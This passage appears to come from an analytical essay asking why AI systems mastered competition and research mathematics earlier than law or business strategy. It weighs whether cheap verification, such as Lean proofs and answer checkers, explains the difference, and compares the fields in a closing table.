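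A defender could reply that research takes much more than abstract reasoning. Mathematicians also rely on spatial intuition and a sense of which ideas are promising, and these may draw on much older parts of the brain. But this reply gives up the claim that abstract thought is a separate and easy skill, a concession close to the objection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Erdil's version of the theory does better because it claims only that machines should master mathematics before skills at which people differ little, not that mathematics is easy for them. So far they have mastered it before plumbing, as he forecast, but not before walking.

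The same seventy years are hard to explain with the verification thesis. Programs could already check formal proofs in the 1950s. If checking were enough, theorem provers should have kept improving until they could do real mathematics, but they stalled at trivial problems.

The arithmetic of the eight attempts helps to explain why. An untrained network that writes 100 symbols at random from an alphabet of 100 has a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of producing one particular proof, so every group would score zero and training could never begin. A simulated robot doesn't have this problem because its score is graded, so it can learn even from falling slightly later than the other robots. Walking controllers could therefore be trained from scratch, while a network that writes proofs needs another source for its first successes.

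A model pretrained on human text has seen definitions, standard methods and many worked proofs, so some of its attempts at a moderately hard problem are right. Text also matters for the hardest problems, because it contains knowledge that a checker does not. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

But text was not enough either. The web was already full of mathematics when OpenAI trained GPT-3, yet Leech and colleagues recall that in 2021 all AI systems struggled with simple primary-school word problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* also says that mathematics used to be "strangely hard" for language models. Progress became fast only after companies combined pretraining with checked answers. Models earned a gold medal less than a year after that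 combination became common, and the Riemann hypothesis was solved about sixteen months later.

In January 2024 Google DeepMind reported a narrower success with AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. It learned from about 100 million geometry problems that a program had generated and solved, instead of the human text used elsewhere. The program could generate proofs because elementary geometry has a small, fixed set of rules. This is good evidence for the verification thesis in such fields, but nobody has shown that the same method could produce the concepts needed for modern number theory.

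The dates suggest that checks and text were both necessary. But computing power also grew enormously over the same period, so the dates don't show how much either would have achieved with the computers of another decade.

### Where a checker helps most

Lu and colleagues measured the value of checking more directly, using 37 language models. One model solved a problem, and a model then judged whether the answer was right. They defined the benefit, which they called the verifier gain, as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all the solver's answers that are correct.

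Suppose a solver gets 40 of 100 answers right. A good verifier accepts 36 of those and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, so 75% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 35 percentage points over the solver alone. A poor verifier accepts the same 36 right answers but also 48 wrong ones, so only 43% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of three points.

The gains were larger in these areas:

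- Sudoku
- 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver has to make a long list of conditions true at once
- school and competition mathematics

They were smaller on questions about common sense, science and social science. Checking the rows of a sudoku doesn't require knowing how anyone found the numbers, but checking a claim about chemistry usually requires knowing the chemistry already. A model with that knowledge would probably have given the right answer in the first place, which is the same difficulty that arose with photographs of cats.

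Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, also gave small gains. Lu and colleagues say this is because there is no shortcut for checking the product, but Rūsiņš Freivalds published one in the 1970s. A program multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers and compares the results, which takes much less work than a full multiplication. A quick check helps only if the verifier uses it, and presumably the models did not use this one.

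These experiments used language models to judge and filter finished answers. They did not train the solvers, so they support verifier's law only indirectly. Lu and colleagues also found that tasks that were easy to solve were generally easy to verify, so it is harder to tell whether ease of solving or ease of verification causes progress.

They also found that models are poor at judging their own work and gain little from checking their own answers. A verifier from a different family of models usually helped most. Strong models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 showed signs of this in 96% of its answers, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. Training on checked answers may therefore have taught models to do some of the verifier's checking themselves.

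### The parts of mathematics that Lean can't check

On 25 November 2026 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version of the Riemann proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. By the next day Rubinstein had confirmed that it proved the same theorems. Lean made this kind of rewriting safe, because any cut that broke the proof would have caused an error.

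Explaining the proof to people has gone more slowly. Rubinstein used three AI models to help write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The 265-page draft of 22 November depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. A few days are too short for a fair comparison, and Anthropic had far greater resources, but no program can check whether readers will understand such a guide.

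dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, describes a similar unevenness in daily work. AI could often do in minutes what would have taken the writer hours, yet overall productivity had risen by only about 50%. The work also includes thinking of theorems worth proving, organising the results and understanding them, and AI was still "pretty bad" at some parts of it. This is one person's impression, but it agrees with the verification thesis, since proving is the part that a machine can check.

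### Law and business strategy

Law is nearly as recent as mathematics. The oldest surviving written laws are about 4,000 years old. Law also has an enormous written record of statutes, judgments and contracts. The evolutionary and data explanations therefore both predict that AI will master law early, while the verification thesis predicts that AI will lag in law.

Nobody can check a legal argument the way Lean checks a proof. A good argument can lose because of weak facts or an unsympathetic judge, and a verdict may take years. But a program with access to court records can check whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation is accurate. If the verification thesis is right, AI should become reliable at citations before it becomes good at judging which argument will persuade a court.

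OpenAI's GDPval test, introduced in September 2025, gives some evidence about work that only people can judge. Professionals in 44 occupations, including law, compared AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

That is fast progress on tasks without an exact check, and it is evidence against any version of the thesis that predicts AI will stay weak at them. But the scores combine all the occupations, and most of the tasks require a single document, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could advise a client through a two-year lawsuit.

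Business strategy is even harder to score. Suppose an ordinary strategy succeeds 45% of the time and a better one 55%. By the usual statistical formula, an experimenter would need about 390 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and might have to wait five years for the results. Training a model would require far more results than that. Companies also face different markets and rarely record the options they rejected, so the data explanation also predicts slow progress.

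Erdil's forecast about senior management will also be slow to test because strategy is hard to score, and the people who would judge AI's advice face the same noise and delay as a training program. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, and nothing in AI's mathematical record rules that out.

| | Competition mathematics | Research mathematics | Law and business strategy |
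|---|---|---|---|
| How old is the skill? | Proofs are about 2,500 years old, though a rough sense of number is far older | The same | Written law is about 4,000 years old and business strategy is younger, though both use old social skills |
| Who or what can check it, and at what cost? | A program with an answer key, almost free; people mark olympiad proofs | Lean, in minutes or hours once someone has written a formal proof; otherwise experts, over months | Courts and markets, over years and with a great deal of luck; experts, who may disagree |
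| How much training data existed? | Many problems with solutions | A large literature, but no solutions to the open problems | Vast legal records; few records of why strategies succeeded |
| When did AI reach human level? | Gold-medal standard in July 2025 | Ahead of people at solving many famous open problems in 2026; not in every part of the work | Close to experts on single documents in many professions by late 2025; unclear for whole cases or company strategy |
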